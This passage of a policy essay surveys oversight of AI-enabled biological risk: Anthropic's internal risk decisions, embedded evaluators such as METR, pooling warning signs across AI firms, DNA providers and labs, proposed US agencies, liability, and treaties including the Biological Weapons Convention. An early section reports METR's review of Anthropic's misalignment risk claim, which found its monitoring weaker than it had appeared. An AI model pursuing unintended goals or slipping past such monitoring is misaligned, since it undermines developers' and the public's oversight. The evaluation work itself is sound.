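Under Anthropic's policy, insiders make the final decision. The company's experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether it is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, need to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right answer.

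In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

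METR's work suggests that access of this kind is worth having. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. But examples that readers of the public report could not see led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

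METR published a second report on 5 November, four days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 (Slashdot, *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models*, 2026). METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated research is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz thinks the company should have treated that threshold as crossed, but the company decided not to. The estimate does not prove Anthropic wrong, because faster research may not mean an equal increase in the pace of progress. Outsiders could use the estimate to challenge Anthropic's decision, but they had no part in making it.

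Both METR reports concern misalignment and AI research, and none of the four groups at OpenAI is primarily a biosecurity organisation. SecureBio does test some models for biological risk before release, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. But SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* warns that access varies between developers and that companies often decide the scope of the testing themselves.

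Public scrutiny works least well in biology because companies have good reason to withhold details of dangerous biological tests. Outside experts with private access therefore matter more for these tests than for coding tests. AI companies should admit a biosecurity group on the same terms that METR has at Anthropic. The group's staff would need clearance to handle hazardous information, and its funding should not depend on the company it is judging.

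Outside evaluators should not necessarily have the power to block a release. A private group with a veto could make mistakes, and nobody would have elected or appointed it to regulate an industry. It would be better for evaluators to publish their judgement and for a public authority to make any binding decision under rules the company could read and challenge.

Existing rules and commitments would still leave large gaps if an Anthropic model crossed CB-2. Anthropic has promised stronger safeguards for such a model, and EU law would require the company to assess and reduce the risk. But the June order would not cover the model unless it also had advanced cyber abilities. Anthropic's own policy would not automatically require an outside review either. It requires one only for a heavily redacted risk report on a model that can automate AI research, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request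 a review at any time. Anthropic could close this last gap itself by requiring an outside review whenever a model crosses CB-2 or comes so close that the company's experts are unsure whether it has.

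## Ways to share oversight among AI companies, biotech firms and regulators

An evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI can examine a model and its safeguards, but cannot see what the company's customers later order from a synthesis provider or do in a laboratory. Joint oversight would combine what AI companies know with what synthesis providers and laboratories know. The term covers anything from a yearly meeting to an agency that can fine companies, so it helps to ask of each proposal who takes part, what information they exchange, who decides, and what happens to a company that refuses.

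### One customer, three mild suspicions

Suppose a small American company uses a general-purpose model to plan research, orders DNA from a synthesis provider and hires a contract laboratory to run the experiment. The AI company notices that the user's questions have little to do with the business described at sign-up. The provider's software does not flag the order, but the customer is vague about what the DNA is for. The laboratory finds it odd that the customer wants its name left off the paperwork.

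All this could be innocent, since a start-up that had changed its plans and feared competitors might behave this way. Some real cases are more alarming. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five incidents, made public by Anthropic, where people concealed which country they were in and sought Claude's help to enhance pathogens or toxins.

Under US law, the AI company may close the account on its own, and the other two firms may each turn down the work. Any of the three may also report a suspected crime to the FBI, generally even if it has signed a confidentiality agreement, but none has seen anything close to a crime.

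The AI company probably has the least freedom to pass on details. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, generally stops the providers it covers from disclosing the content of customers' messages without consent, legal process or an emergency that threatens someone's life. It is less clear how far the Act applies to chatbot conversations, but a cautious lawyer would advise the company not to share a mild suspicion.

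To sell to federally funded researchers, the synthesis provider will have to report flagged orders and unresolved concerns once NSTM-6 takes full effect. But a plausible answer over the phone would resolve this concern, leaving the provider nothing to report. The contract laboratory has probably promised to keep its client's business confidential, and no general federal rule requires it to report odd behaviour. Today, all three firms would probably do the work and never learn of each other's doubts.

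Pooling the three observations would help, though perhaps less than expected. Suppose that one customer in a million is malicious, and that each warning sign appears in 2% of honest customers and 40% of malicious ones, independently of the others. Among a million customers, about 20,000 honest ones would show any given sign, but only about eight would show all three (1,000,000 × 0.02³). The malicious customer would have a 6.4% chance of showing all three (0.4³). A customer who showed all three would therefore have less than a 1% chance of being malicious (0.064 ÷ 8.064).

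These figures are invented. Real warning signs would not be independent, because a secretive start-up would tend to show all of them, so more than eight honest people would come under suspicion. A match across sectors is a good reason to call the customer and ask a few more questions, but not to ban them.

### A discussion forum and an industry body

NTI's AIxBio Global Forum brings together experts and policymakers from many countries to work on practical safeguards. They exchange ideas but not confidential customer information. The forum cannot make binding decisions, and companies that ignore its advice face no penalty.

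The forum's best-known publication is the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* of July 2025. The signatories warned that AI could make attacks easier, enable worse pathogens and weaken defences such as disease surveillance and DNA screening. They thought someone might be able to misuse AI to design a pathogen worse than any in nature "within the next few years" if safeguards did not improve, though NTI notes the timeline is uncertain.

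The forum would not deal with the odd customer itself, but it might help indirectly, because employees who have met people from the other sectors know whom to call. Such contacts were a large part of why the Microsoft team could get the flaw in DNA screening fixed before announcing it.

The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower membership and can exchange more sensitive information. Leading AI companies set it up as a nonprofit to identify good practice on severe risks. It has published a preliminary taxonomy of safeguards against biological misuse, based on discussions with its own experts and others in biosafety and biosecurity. In March 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

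In the hypothetical case, such an arrangement might reveal that a second AI company had doubts about the same customer, but it would not reveal the DNA order, because synthesis providers and contract laboratories do not belong to it. Membership is also voluntary, so a company that disliked a decision could leave.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest that the Frontier Model Forum run a trusted-access programme across several companies for the most sophisticated biological models. Honest scientists would not have to apply to each company separately. But one mistaken rejection could shut a scientist out of every participating company's models, as could a mistake in a shared list of banned users.

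### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced a different sort of partnership on 24 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, split equally. OpenAI will provide computing power, model credits and trusted access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide model credits, access and technical support. Up to £200 million of the potential £300 million total is therefore in kind, and its value depends partly on prices that the companies set.

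The lab will be an independent non-profit. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds biological AI models, will collaborate on research. The lab will also work with the government agencies responsible for human health, animal health and defence science. Its first projects are meant to detect emerging biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

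This is a joint effort to build defences, and only loosely a form of oversight. The government has not announced any power for the lab to inspect a company, see customer records or block a model, and a company could withdraw without breaking any rule. The lab would have no part in the invented case unless the customer's work led to an outbreak. The lab's tools might then help detect the disease sooner.

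Company funding does little harm while the lab is developing vaccines, but it would matter much more if ministers later asked the lab to assess the models of the companies that supply its computing power. The government has promised a scientific advisory committee drawn from academia, industry and the non-profit sector, but has not yet given details. A rule barring a funder's staff from helping to assess its products would be much easier to adopt now than after a dispute.

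### A single responsible agency

*Deterrence by Resilience*, the Harvard plan by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, includes the most detailed proposal for a single agency. Its title refers to the idea that attackers will be less tempted if they expect the country to detect an attack quickly, trace its source and limit the damage. The plan therefore covers detection, attribution and response as well as prevention, and it discusses AI in the prevention chapter.

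The United States now has no mandatory framework for evaluating models' biological risks before release, a gap that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also identifies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests advanced models only if their developers agree. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to turn it into a regulator that could:

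- decide which models the rules cover and what level of risk is too high;
- test those models and try to defeat their safeguards;
- review incidents, companies' internal governance and their safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough);
- fine companies that fail to comply, or refer them to other regulators.

CAISI could also write rules for models that fall below the general compute threshold but have strong biological abilities or were trained on biological data. These rules could cover Evo 2. Developers would have to test covered models before release, keep the results and test again after major updates. The evaluations would have to be reproducible.

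The plan would also require AI developers, cloud providers and relevant research institutions to report dangerous capabilities, unauthorised access to sensitive models, failed safeguards and evidence of malicious misuse. CAISI would keep the reports in a secure database and send Congress anonymised lessons from them. A "fusion cell" inside CAISI would bring together AI specialists and national security staff from the Commerce, Energy, Defense and health departments and the intelligence agencies to share information quickly.

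This plan might still miss a customer whose questions don't match its business description. Such a mismatch is not evidence of malicious misuse, so the AI company would have no duty to report it. The list of who must report does not name synthesis providers, and a commercial contract laboratory may not count as a research institution. Reports about DNA orders would go to federal authorities separately, under NSTM-6. The fusion cell could connect these with reports made under the plan only if it received both, and it would need a firm link with the FBI, which the plan does not name as a separate member.

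Congress could fix this fairly easily by adding synthesis providers and contract laboratories to the list and creating a category of confidential report for concerns that fall well short of proof. The agency would then need enough staff to read many reports about people who pose no threat.

The plan's list of powers also does not explicitly include the power to stop deployment, even though Harvard's Belfer Center, which published the plan, counts the lack of that power among the weaknesses of US oversight. A fine may not deter a company that expects to earn far more from an early release. If Congress wants the agency to be able to delay a dangerous model, it should say so in the law and provide for appeals, given how much trouble the improvised use of export controls caused in June.

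The proposed single agency would also cover only AI models. A new central office would manage biological data, a federally supported platform would host sensitive tools, and a team in the health department would coordinate biosecurity across the government. This division is sensible because few people are expert in all these subjects, but someone would still have to make sure the offices communicate with each other.

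Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would also reward companies that exceeded the minimum, for instance through independent audits and integration with DNA screening. These companies could get tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits. They argue that careful companies now bear costs that their competitors avoid. The government could attach safety conditions to its own contracts, grants and cloud credits without a new law.

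Bills already before Congress would require much less. One would direct the health department to write a strategy for AI-related health threats, and another would have the Department of Homeland Security assess how terrorists use generative AI. Neither would oblige a company to do anything about a dangerous model.

### An independent expert board

An expert board could make decisions instead of the companies or the agencies that fund research. The proposed Pathogen Data Board is the most complete example, though it would deal only with data. A board with broader responsibilities might include specialists in AI, laboratory safety, DNA synthesis, law and public health. Its power over companies would depend entirely on the law that created it.

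The EU's draft Biotech Act contains a weaker form of shared oversight. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, an expert advisory group would monitor biological AI models throughout their life. If the group suspected that a model posed a "biological systemic risk", it could alert EU institutions and, where relevant, refer the matter to the bodies that oversee the AI Act. Regulators would decide how to respond.

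A board that meets every few weeks is poorly suited to handling individual suspicious customers. It would be better at writing rules on what counts as a warning sign, when a firm must report it, and how long anyone may keep the record.

| Design | Who takes part | What information they exchange | Who decides | What happens to those who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIxBio Global Forum | Experts and policymakers from many countries | Research and policy ideas | Nobody | Nothing |
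| Frontier Model Forum | AI companies | Threats, vulnerabilities, safety methods | Each company for itself | They stay outside or leave |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Government, AI companies, scientists | Models, expertise, research results | The lab, on its own research | They lose their part in the research |
| Single agency (Harvard plan) | Government, with companies under a duty to report | Test results, incidents, evidence of misuse | The agency | Fines, loss of federal contracts |
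| Expert board | Independent specialists | Whatever the law lets them demand | The board, or a regulator it advises | Whatever penalty the law sets |

The agency has the best chance of connecting the three suspicions, because it could require reports and combine them with what the government already knows. But it would work better alongside the other designs. An expert board independent of industry and the agency could set the reporting rules, the industry body could develop the testing methods, and the agency would enforce the rules.

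### RAND's layered plan

RAND published a plan, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, in the same month as Harvard's. It covers only events about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse and focuses mostly on preventing a release, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). RAND sorted possible attackers into six types, from a person with few resources to a state whose AI and biology are nearly as advanced as America's.

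Controls on information and materials may stop a lone individual, but a state has its own scientists and laboratories, so other countries mostly have to deter it. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. Because different attackers require different defences, RAND proposes nine overlapping measures in four classes. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes the aims of the four classes. Guerra, who led the RAND report, discusses several of the measures in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026).

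| Aim | Examples | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Manage access to information | Tiered access to the biological tools and data most open to misuse | Model developers, universities, data repositories, funders |
| Disrupt access to materials | Compulsory screening of DNA orders and of synthesis machines | Synthesis providers, machine manufacturers, Congress |
| Detect misuse early | Pooling warning signs | AI companies, synthesis providers, government agencies |
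| Deter attacks | Spotting outbreaks early, tracing their source, responding fast | Health and intelligence agencies, vaccine developers |

The third row covers customers shared by several parties. ScholarPeer reports that pooling information about such customers could expose patterns that each party alone would dismiss as noise. This would mainly expose people who have to buy their supplies from others, since a state with its own laboratories leaves few traces with commercial suppliers.

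The plan would place the greatest demands on academia. Guerra told Owens that much of the data and many of the tools at drug and biotech companies are already proprietary, but was more worried about open tools and data, including those from universities. Guerra wants large public projects to produce the data needed for cures, with tiered access to the data most open to misuse. Owens notes that such restrictions could slow research, and universities would bear most of that loss.

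The hardest measures would take more than four years to set up, and several would be less effective if the United States acted alone. A government would do well to start with measures that need only domestic action and existing technology, such as compulsory DNA screening.

In January 2026, RAND and Helena, an organisation that works on global problems, brought 22 people from AI research, biotechnology, biosecurity and ethics to Washington to work out who should do what. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that small teams each took one part of the path to an attack and proposed ways to block it. For each idea, they drafted an early plan that set out the responsibilities of the parties involved, and asked how the idea might fail, which is done too rarely in this field. However, the invited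 participants could not commit their sectors to any of these plans.

RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes an earlier workshop that RAND and NTI held with about 25 experts alongside the 2025 Paris AI summit. The participants recommended "if–then" rules, which tie a measurable warning sign to an agreed response, so that officials can act before anyone has fully estimated the risk. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, likewise argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and calls for clear triggers to be set before a crisis. For the invented customer, a rule might be that if firms in two different sectors report the same person within a year, a named official must contact that person within ten days.

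The agreement among these plans is encouraging, but some of the same people worked on more than one of them. Guerra signed the Global Forum's statement, co-wrote the account of the January workshop and led the RAND plan. Beth Cameron of Brown University also signed the statement and contributed to the Harvard plan. This agreement among a fairly small group of specialists is weaker support than if separate groups had reached the same conclusions independently.

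### A record that travels with the order

Firms could also share information without creating a new body. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, propose that design software keep a verifiable log, which the customer would send to the synthesis provider with the order. The provider could then see some of how the design was made without asking the AI company to report on its customer.

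Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) give the idea some support in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*. They collected proposals for preventing misuse, judged each by its feasibility and likely impact, and included checking such logs before synthesis among their seven priorities.

In the invented case, a log might explain the customer's vague answers or make them look more suspicious. An honest customer could use it to show quickly that the order matched the research. But a missing log would mean little while most tools don't produce one, and anyone can alter an open-weight tool. The provider would also need staff who could interpret the logs, and Berke and colleagues acknowledge that institutions have limited capacity to review them.

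They recommend settling how the system would be governed before spending more on the technology, while groups of synthesis providers test the system voluntarily. This is the right order because few companies will volunteer to use a log that reveals a company's design methods to its supplier unless someone has first decided who may read it and for what purpose.

### Objections from companies and their customers

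Competition law is an obstacle to the industry-led designs. US courts can treat an agreement among rivals to refuse a customer as an illegal boycott, and an agreement to delay new models could look like a way to limit competition. Exchanging technical findings about safety is much less legally risky than deciding together whom to serve or when to release models.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects banks from lawsuits for telling each other about customers they suspect of laundering money or financing terrorism, provided they notify the Treasury and keep the information secure. Congress could pass an equivalent for biological risk. The law should protect the sharing of warnings but leave each company to make its own decision about the customer, so that firms could not use it to shut out a competitor.

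Firms need to share very little information to discover that they have a customer in common, which makes trade secrets easier to protect. Each firm could use a secret key, which the system's operator would not hold, to turn the customer's verified identity into a code. The operator would compare the codes and ask for a name only when codes from different sectors matched. Nobody would have to disclose a DNA sequence, a conversation or the details of an experiment at that stage. Participants in the 2025 workshop also wanted ways to share information that preserve privacy, according to RAND.

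A synthesis provider knows who its customers are, but an AI company may have little more than an email address for many of its users. Matching AI users to synthesis customers would therefore work best for people in managed access programmes, who have already been vetted, and worst for the anonymous users who worry people most. AI companies could identify some of those anonymous users, without burdening everyone, by asking for identification when a user's biology questions first raise concern.

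Customers have the most to lose from a careless system. In the hypothetical calculation, nearly everyone who showed all three warning signs was honest. A scientist who appears on a shared list may lose access to tools, DNA and laboratory services at the same time, perhaps without knowing why. The law should require a person to review each match, forbid refusing service because of a match alone, and require the deletion, after a fixed period, of records that lead to no further action. Customers also need a way to challenge an adverse decision, even if investigators sometimes have to delay telling them about it.

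Critics may also fear that companies will end up running their own oversight, since governments depend on them for knowledge. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want binding rules, but accept that the government cannot keep pace with the technology without working closely with industry. Companies can supply evidence and comment on draft rules without having a vote. Funding oversight through compulsory fees would also be safer than relying on donations, because companies could not threaten to withdraw the money after an unfavourable decision.

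Another difficulty is that each sector finds it easy to support rules for another, as AI executives did in the June 2026 appeal for compulsory DNA screening. But self-interest does not fully explain support for the appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that supporters included some members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

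A single bill could require AI companies to report worrying use, synthesis providers to screen orders, and contract laboratories to check their clients. This would test each sector's sincerity, because a sector would find it harder to support the general aim while opposing only its own part. But a larger bill would draw more opposition, and Congress should not hold up DNA screening, which already has bipartisan support, while it negotiates the rest.

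### Liability and insurance

The law could make companies pay for the harm they fail to prevent instead of telling them what to share. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* explains that people who may have to pay for an accident have a reason to be careful, and that insurers can reward safer practice through their prices and conditions. Neither liability nor insurance requires a regulator to understand every new model.

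Sherwood-Randall and colleagues discuss two main forms of liability. Under negligence, an injured person must show that a company failed to take reasonable care, which the law could define using risk assessments, tests and safety procedures like those that California requires. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. They compare some high-risk AI systems to wild animals such as tigers, because a model can respond differently to the same input and so its developer cannot fully control it. A person who keeps a tiger is responsible for what it does, even if the cage is good.

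Either form works poorly for the worst cases. If a pandemic did $10 trillion of damage and the responsible company was worth $100 billion, victims could recover at most 1% of their losses from it. The company would have little financial reason to distinguish between a catastrophe just large enough to bankrupt it and one a hundred times larger. The victims would also have to prove where the outbreak came from, possibly in another country's courts, and which firm's mistake had caused it.

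This last problem is especially hard when several firms share the work. NTI points out that an AI developer knows what its model can do, the researcher knows the purpose of the project and the laboratory controls the experiment. In the invented case, each firm could reasonably say that its own suspicion was too mild to act on.

Liability could even discourage firms from checking for misuse. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that the company failed to alert police to threats made on its platform before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. If courts punish companies for ignoring warning signs they detected, some companies will report more, but others may monitor less. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring a basic level of monitoring and protecting companies that report concerns in good faith.

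The White House's proposed legislative framework of March 2026 asked Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. That would include use by bioterrorists, so depending on its wording, such a law could remove much of the pressure that state liability rules might put on developers.

Insurance is more promising for accidents. NTI contrasts contamination that temporarily closes a laboratory with a release that keeps spreading after the laboratory has done everything it can. An insurer can estimate the cost of a closure and charge less to a laboratory with better equipment and training. It has far less information for pricing a pandemic, and would probably exclude one from the policy or cap the payment. Requiring contract laboratories to carry insurance would therefore help most with ordinary safety, though an insurer that asked who the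 clients were might also discover a customer who wanted to stay anonymous.

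## Oversight across borders

An American agency could link a customer's AI account to a DNA order only if it had authority over both the AI company and the DNA supplier. If the customer had downloaded a model from a foreign website and bought the DNA in a country without screening rules, the agency would have no records to link. A rule in one country fails if people can get the same tool, data or service from another. Moving an activity to wherever the rules are weakest is called regulatory arbitrage, and Bloomfield and colleagues point out that it has already caused trouble in regulating encryption and data privacy.

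How serious the problem is depends on what the rule controls:

| What the rule controls | Where a national rule runs out | What the country can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Anyone can download a model published abroad | Very little once the weights are public |
| Published pathogen data | Foreign archives stay open | Restrict new data from its own laboratories |
| Hosted models | Foreign companies set their own terms | Impose duties on companies that want customers there |
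| Synthetic DNA | Foreign providers may not screen | Forbid unscreened sales into its territory |

Open-weight models are the hardest to control across borders because if even one country has no rule, a developer can release a model there and people everywhere can download an identical copy for free within minutes. Synthetic DNA is the easiest, since a provider has to take payment and ship a package, and usually wants to keep selling in rich countries. Even so, a screening rule protects a country only from people who order DNA there, and a virus made and released elsewhere could still arrive by plane.

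A foreign laboratory could publish biological data that an American one had to restrict, but Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield say that most data at the higher Biosecurity Data Levels come from the United States. American controls could therefore achieve a good deal alone, at least until other countries produce more of these data.

### Where the developers are

Bloomfield and colleagues checked the author affiliations on 59 publications about biological models. At least one author was based in the United States for 58% of the publications, in the United Kingdom for 19%, in China for 14% and in Germany for 14%. The four countries together accounted for 83% of the publications. Of the 20 models trained with the most computing power, all but two involved a US author, and one of those two was a modified version of a model from Meta, an American company.

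Judging by these figures, an American law could have covered nearly all the largest models of the time. But about 25 of the 59 publications had no US author, and small models can be dangerous too. The count dates from 2024 and relied on a list of 90 models. Epoch AI has since catalogued more than a thousand newer ones, so the American share may well have changed.

US law can't always stop the release of a model that a US laboratory helped build. Suppose a laboratory in Boston and one abroad build a model together, and an American agency orders them to keep the weights private. If the foreign partner already has a copy and its country has no such rule, it can publish the model anyway. The agency would have to act earlier, by requiring the American laboratory to keep the only copy until the model has been evaluated. That would be awkward for honest collaborators, so it makes sense only for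 models trained on the most hazardous data.

Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to harmonise their standards, but they want the countries with the most advanced AI to put effective evaluations first, even if this makes the rules less uniform. That seems right, because waiting for every country to agree would let the most reluctant one delay the rest.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

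The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest thing to a worldwide rule. It bans states from developing, stockpiling, acquiring, transferring or using biological weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, partly because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that even restrictions on breweries were considered in earlier efforts at control. In the 1990s governments began to negotiate a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Verification is harder still for AI because a model's weights fit on a drive and can be in many places at once, whereas an inspector can visit a factory and count its tanks.

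In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to try again. It has to agree by consensus, so any country can block the result. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed a second working group to design verification measures, which might include site visits, compulsory declarations and ways to investigate suspected violations. The second group would report to the treaty's Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032. Even if the present talks succeed completely, therefore, they would not produce inspections soon, although the chair suggested in August 2026 that the 2027 review conference might put some other decisions into effect at once.

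By the end of August, negotiators had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). But no country is bound by its agreement to any paragraph until all of them accept the whole report. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned whether verification measures should be legally binding (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). The last session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to settle the rest. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned that the process could implode without an agreement.

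For AI, the most useful part of the draft may be a standing group of scientific advisers. Negotiators have agreed that it would report to the treaty's members every year. The treaty has no permanent body to assess new technology, a gap that UN Secretary-General António Guterres criticised in a message to the December session. The advisers could give governments a shared account of what biological AI models can do, which would help even without verification. They would need more support than the treaty has now. Its secretariat has four full-time staff, and the 2025 draft would raise the number to seven.

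Managed access could run into an old dispute about trade. The Biological Weapons Convention promises members the fullest possible exchange of materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some countries stress this promise, while others insist on their right to refuse transfers that might contribute to a weapon. A government whose scientists could not use an American biological model might reasonably see the refusal as a broken promise. A measure like the US order in June, which barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, would strengthen its case. Access criteria based on a scientist's work and safeguards would be easier to defend than criteria based on nationality.

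Verification checks what governments do, so it would also do little to stop the people most AI controls are aimed at. In a working paper published by the United Nations, the United States urged the group to address bioterrorism as well, mainly by helping countries write and enforce their own laws. Such help may matter more for AI than inspections.

### China's own rules

China, unlike the United States, has a general biosecurity law that applies to both public and private laboratories, regardless of who funds the research. The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk work, and they must get approval or register it first. Individuals may not buy or own equipment and biological agents on a control list, and organisations that buy them must register the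 purchase so that officials can trace it.

The law covers laboratories and materials, though, not the release of AI models. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, does address models. It lists the risk that AI could help extremists gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) also cites the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and an action plan of July 2025, which set out China's position on international cooperation.

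China has also promoted voluntary standards for scientists. Tianjin University wrote the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a model for codes of conduct, with Johns Hopkins and an international network of science academies. The 2025 draft of the working group's report welcomed the guidelines as useful. In August 2026, however, the United States proposed deleting the reference, while China refused to accept any wording weaker than "acknowledge". If the two governments cannot agree to mention a voluntary code that Americans helped to write, binding limits on AI models will be very hard to negotiate.

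### Proposals for US–China cooperation

People outside government have found more common ground. In February 2026 NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) published a *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*. It grew out of "Track II" talks, in which experts from two countries meet without officially representing their governments. The statement asks the international community to:

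- make compulsory the screening of DNA and RNA orders and of the customers who place them, in line with each country's own laws;
- assess new biological risks jointly, including those that involve AI;
- develop technical safeguards against the misuse of biological AI;
- draft shared standards for overseeing dual-use research;
- guard against "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which both organisations think nobody should ever create.

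The statement also calls for cooperation against misuse by non-state actors and for training new biosecurity specialists. It binds neither government. Its most concrete request is for DNA screening, where each country can already do a good deal alone. It contains no proposal on open-weight models or published data, where cooperation would help most. An agreement on screening would still be useful, and would give officials from both countries practice working together on something less contentious than AI models.

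In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith argues that dangerous open models threaten both countries, so neither gains from letting them spread. Goldsmith proposes that the United States build up its intelligence on biological threats, watch online forums for signs of people developing harmful models, and remain willing to exchange warnings with China. The United States would also seek common standards for laboratories that work for private clients. Shared warnings might help investigators find a user or prompt defenders to update a diagnostic test, but a released model cannot be recalled, so warnings are a poor substitute for testing models before release.

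*China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026) reports that after a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The channel could be used to send a warning about a biological model, but neither government announced a duty to send one. The summit left the rivalry over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

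Lewis, writing a few weeks before the summit, thought that calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons were unrealistic. Such an agreement would need a small number of participants who shared a sense of danger and a wish to act on it. Lewis saw no sign that China or Russia wanted serious talks, and warned that China might negotiate mainly to slow American progress. In earlier arms talks, China had proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

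The new channel weakens the claim that China won't talk, though it is far from an agreement. Lewis also argues that countries avoid biological weapons mainly because the weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. This is a good argument about states, but it is less reassuring about individuals who don't care whom they infect, who are the subject of the NTI and CACDA statement.

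In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton argues that if the United States tries to keep powerful AI from China, Chinese leaders may suspect that the United States wants the technology for weapons and seek to use it that way themselves. This suspicion would be hard to disprove because the same tools can help make both weapons and medicines. Telling the other side in advance which biological models a control covers, and why, would take little effort and might prevent some of this mistrust.

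### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Its reasoning, set out in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The signatories promised outside testing of models "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents and ways to shut systems down. But the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticised it as weak, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

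The Call contains no binding commitments on biology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but they had already accepted more detailed commitments on biological risk under the EU's code of practice. The academic groups that publish most biological models did not sign it, and neither did the United States, China, Google or Meta. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that the two governments had also stayed out of a declaration on military AI in February. The promise of shared alerts is probably the most useful part for biosecurity, if the signatories agree on what counts as a biological incident and who should be told about it.

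Two weeks later, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The appeal covered AI in general, so governments would still have to decide whether to include biological models. His December message was more specific about biology. Neither statement was binding, because a Secretary-General can put a subject on the agenda but cannot oblige states to act.

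### Treaty or market access

Only a treaty could commit governments to limits on what people in their countries publish. It would also give poorer countries a say in rules that affect their scientists. But the history of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that a treaty open to all countries could take decades and still lack enforcement.

A country or bloc with a large market can set conditions for anyone who wants to sell there, without needing other governments to agree. The proposed EU Biotech Act would do this for synthetic DNA, and the EU's AI Act already does it for the most powerful general-purpose models. A company may then follow the strictest rules everywhere, as some DNA providers might under the US screening policy.

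Whether a company complies with a market's screening rules depends on how much it sells there. As an invented example, suppose a DNA provider makes $10 million in profit a year and screening would cost it $300,000. If 30% of its profit comes from the regulated market, leaving would cost it $3 million, so it will screen. If only 1% does, leaving would cost it $100,000, so it will do better to leave.

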